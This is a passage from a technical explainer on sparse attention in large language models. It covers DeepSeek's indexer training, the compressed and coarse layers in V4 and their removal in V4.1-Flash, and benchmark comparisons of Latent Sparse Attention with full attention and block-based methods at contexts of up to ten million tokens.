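Here k is the token's indexer key, and q₁, q₂ and the weights w₁, w₂ come from the current position. If two indexer heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their dot products are 2 and −1, the negative dot product counts as 0 and the score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. The calculation takes little compute because it uses few heads and 8-bit numbers.

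Training went in two stages:

1. DeepSeek froze the model and kept its attention dense. For each position, it added up the attention weights of all the main heads in a layer and divided by their total, which gives one share per token. It trained the indexer to match these shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of error. This took only 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on another 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned only from predicting the next token. The indexer kept learning to match the main heads, but only on the 2,048 tokens that it had selected.

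The later training that turned the model into an assistant also used sparse attention.

All the main heads in a layer share one selection, so a token that matters to a single head could in principle be left out. With a perfect indexer, this would rarely happen to tokens with large weights. In a layer with 128 heads, a token to which one head gives a weight of 0.07 receives at least 0.07/128, or 0.00055, of the layer's total attention. Fewer than 2,048 tokens can have a share that large, because the shares add up to 1, so the token is certain to be selected. A token with a weight of 0.001 in every head has a share of 0.001, so it would be selected too. Only tokens with small weights in nearly all heads can be left out.

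The real indexer is less reliable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights errors by a token's true share of attention, so training pushes the indexer strongly to find the large weights but only weakly to rank the small ones correctly. In the second stage, the comparison covers only the selected tokens, so training doesn't directly correct the indexer when it misses a token. Its ability to find such tokens depends on what it learned in the first stage and from similar tokens that it did select.

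### Was the sparse model as good as the dense one?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the first sparse version, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, with no substantial loss on short or long texts. The two versions had similar ratings in November 2025 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The report also cites outside tests that used new material. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts, and did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench, another long-context test.

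These comparisons make it unlikely that the selection badly damaged the model, but they don't isolate its effect, because the sparse model was trained on almost a trillion more tokens than the dense one it came from. DeepSeek made the comparison fairer by using the same kind of data for this extra training as in the dense model's long-context training, and by giving both models the same later training. A stricter test would give the dense model the same extra training.

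The indexer also scores every token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, while the main attention's work now grows only in proportion to the length. The model therefore still uses the keys of distant, low-scoring tokens to compute scores, even though it no longer adds up their value vectors.

### Fine detail in some layers, a coarse view in others

In DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, some layers attend only to selected parts of a shortened version of the text, while others attend to all of the text coarsely. These two types of layer alternate through most of the model.

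In the selecting layers, the model makes one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted sum of vectors from eight neighbouring tokens, and neighbouring entries share four of those tokens. An indexer then picks the best 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, or 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. In the other layers, each entry stands for 128 tokens, and every head attends to all of the entries. For a million-token text, each selecting layer has about 262,000 entries and each of the other layers has 8,192.

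Every layer also attends to the last 128 tokens in their original form. Without this window, the first tokens of a text would have no entry to attend to, according to the DeepSeek-V4 guide from vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models. This is because an entry for 128 tokens is complete only after the last of them, and a token may not attend to anything later than itself. vLLM estimates that the compressed cache for a million tokens takes 9.6 GiB, compared with 83.9 GiB for a V3.2-style model with the same number of layers and numerical precision.

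The coarse layers contain many small weights, but each applies to an entry that combines 128 tokens, not to a single token. If a head divides its attention evenly among 8,192 entries, each entry gets about 0.00012, and each original token gets about a millionth. The model fixes how much each token contributes to an entry when it creates the entry, so that contribution can't depend on later queries. A head can give more weight to one stretch of 128 tokens than to another, but it can't pick out a word inside it. These entries are similar to the averages that can replace the tail in a dense model, except that the model learns during training what to store in them. Such a layer could, for example, track how often a topic comes up in different parts of a book.

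The learned constant in the denominator also remains useful because there are few entries. In the example with z = 10 and equal scores of 0, the weight assigned to no entry would be 0.97 with the 640 entries of a selecting layer in V4-Flash and 0.73 with the 8,320 entries of a coarse layer, compared with 0.02 for a million separate tokens.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in its article on *DeepSeek-V4* that using one mechanism in all layers wastes capacity, because layers attend in different ways. On a test of retrieving one of eight similar items, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, but 0.59 with a million. On questions about a collection of documents totalling a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores of 62.0 for V4-Pro, 53.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. We can't tell from these scores how much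 the coarse layers contributed, because every part of a model affects its score.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops the coarse layers

Five months later, DeepSeek removed the coarse layers. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The first two attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the others attend to this window and 512 selected entries. The entries are more detailed than before.

| Layers with a million tokens of text | Tokens per entry | Stored entries | Entries attended to |
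|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, selecting | 4 | 262,144 | 512 |
| V4-Flash, coarse | 128 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| V4.1-Flash, layers 3–20 | 2 | 524,288 | 512 |
| V4.1-Flash, layers 21–40 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 512 |

Most layers of V4.1-Flash reuse a selection from an earlier layer instead of making their own. Layers 3–20 make three selections between them, and layers 21–40 make five. A newly generated token can therefore attend directly to at most 3 × 1,024 + 5 × 512 = 5,632 distant tokens in the entire model, or about 0.5% of a million.

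V4.1-Flash evidently works without a layer that adds up content from the whole text. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, its basic version scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and newer training data. It gained 5.8 points over V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 9.9 on HumanEval, a programming test, but only 0.5 on LongBench-V2. Losing the coarse layers may have limited its use of long texts, but the much smaller cache could also be responsible. V4.1-Flash also did slightly worse than V4-Flash on some tests with short texts, so the pattern isn't strong evidence either way.

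V4.1-Flash may also get a coarse view of the text in other ways. An indexer still scans the whole text in four of its layers, but it only selects which entries the heads can use and adds no content. More importantly, layers 21–40 attend to entries that the model computes from the output of layer 20. By then, each token's vector can contain information that earlier layers collected from many other parts of the text. A single selected entry can therefore summarize a paragraph or a chapter, even though it nominally stands for one token.

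### Does training have to start with dense attention?

V3.2 began as a dense model, and V4-Flash used dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gives a reason to start with dense attention. Attention changes rapidly in the first few hundred training steps, and its entropy drops sharply before partly recovering. An indexer that selects tokens then often picks uninformative ones, so the main model learns from poorly chosen tokens and the indexer learns from a poor model. Starting with a short period of full attention improved results on short texts and on retrieval from long ones.

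DeepSeek nevertheless trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first step, on sequences of 64,000 tokens, and reports no instability over 45 trillion tokens. So starting with dense attention helps in some designs but is not always necessary.

The difference may be smaller than it seems. DeepSeek fills each training sequence with separate documents, and tokens attend only to their own document. In a document of 600 tokens, the selected entries and the recent window cover the whole document, so attention is in effect dense. If many of the training documents are short, the model often trains with full attention even though its designers never switched the selection off.

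### A natively sparse model that matches full attention

In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained small models with the same architecture and data, changing only the attention. Each model had about 500 million parameters and 24 layers, six of which used attention and 18 linear attention.

Their method groups tokens with similar keys into buckets and stores one central key for each bucket, without using a separate indexer. To select tokens, it compares the queries with the central keys, scores each bucket by the best match from any head, and takes tokens from the highest-scoring buckets until it has 2,048. It then adds the last 512 tokens and four sink tokens. Because each bucket is scored by its best match, a single head can bring in a token that all the others would ignore. The model learns only from predicting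 the next token, without a dense model as a teacher.

The alternatives attended to about the same number of tokens, roughly 2,560. NSA and PISA are earlier methods that select blocks of 64 consecutive tokens, and PISA finds its blocks by searching a tree. The validation loss is for texts of 128,000 tokens, and the other columns are scores on RULER.

| Attention | Validation loss | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
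|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.085 | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 1.085 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |
| PISA | 1.100 | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| NSA | 1.117 | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| Recent tokens only | 1.154 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

At 128,000 tokens, the model attended to 2% of the text and predicted the next token as well as the model with full attention, though its RULER score was slightly lower. The block methods used as many tokens but scored far worse, so the number of tokens attended to does not alone determine the result. A block of 64 tokens may contain only one useful token, but all 64 count toward the budget. A bucket of similar keys can gather useful tokens from different parts of the text.

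The comparison is limited evidence that a model can learn without small weights. As in the Qwen3.5 models, information could also reach the output through the linear attention layers. In addition, the first 100 billion training tokens came in texts of only about 4,000 tokens, where a budget of 2,560 tokens covers all the preceding text at more than 60% of positions. The model had to work with a small fraction of its context only during the last 12 billion tokens, which came in texts of 128,000 tokens. Kubicek and colleagues have not yet tested native training on larger models or longer texts.

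### Finding the few tokens among ten million

As texts get longer, searching for the right tokens starts to take more time than attending to them. Kubicek and colleagues measured this in GLM-5.3-Flash, a sparse-attention model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When one of its layers processed the last part of a 10-million-token text, the indexer, which does the searching, took 98% of the time.

They therefore also adapted their method to models that were already trained. They froze the model and trained only small matrices that map its queries and keys into a space where relevant tokens are easy to find. In Qwen-3.8-27B, which normally uses full attention in these layers, one layer then processed the last part of a 10-million-token input 72 times as fast. The tree version of the method, which searches groups of buckets before single buckets, needs even less computation on very long texts, but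 it lost accuracy beyond a million tokens on GLM-5.3-Flash.

With contexts of up to a million tokens, the adapted Qwen model scored within five points of full attention. At 10 million tokens, it attended to about 4,600 of them (0.05%) and scored higher than full attention. It scored 63.9 versus 59.9 on RULER, and 29.1 versus 19.8 on PaperTrail, a test that hides connected made-up facts in a large collection of scientific papers.

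The RULER difference could be chance, since the researchers used only 20 prompts per task at this length. But we would expect both results if full attention spreads over millions of irrelevant tokens and selection removes most of them. The model was also used far beyond its advertised context length, where full attention is probably at its weakest. Selection did not solve the hardest tasks, which were finding one entry among many similar ones and counting common words. Scores fell most on these tasks with full attention and with every sparse method.
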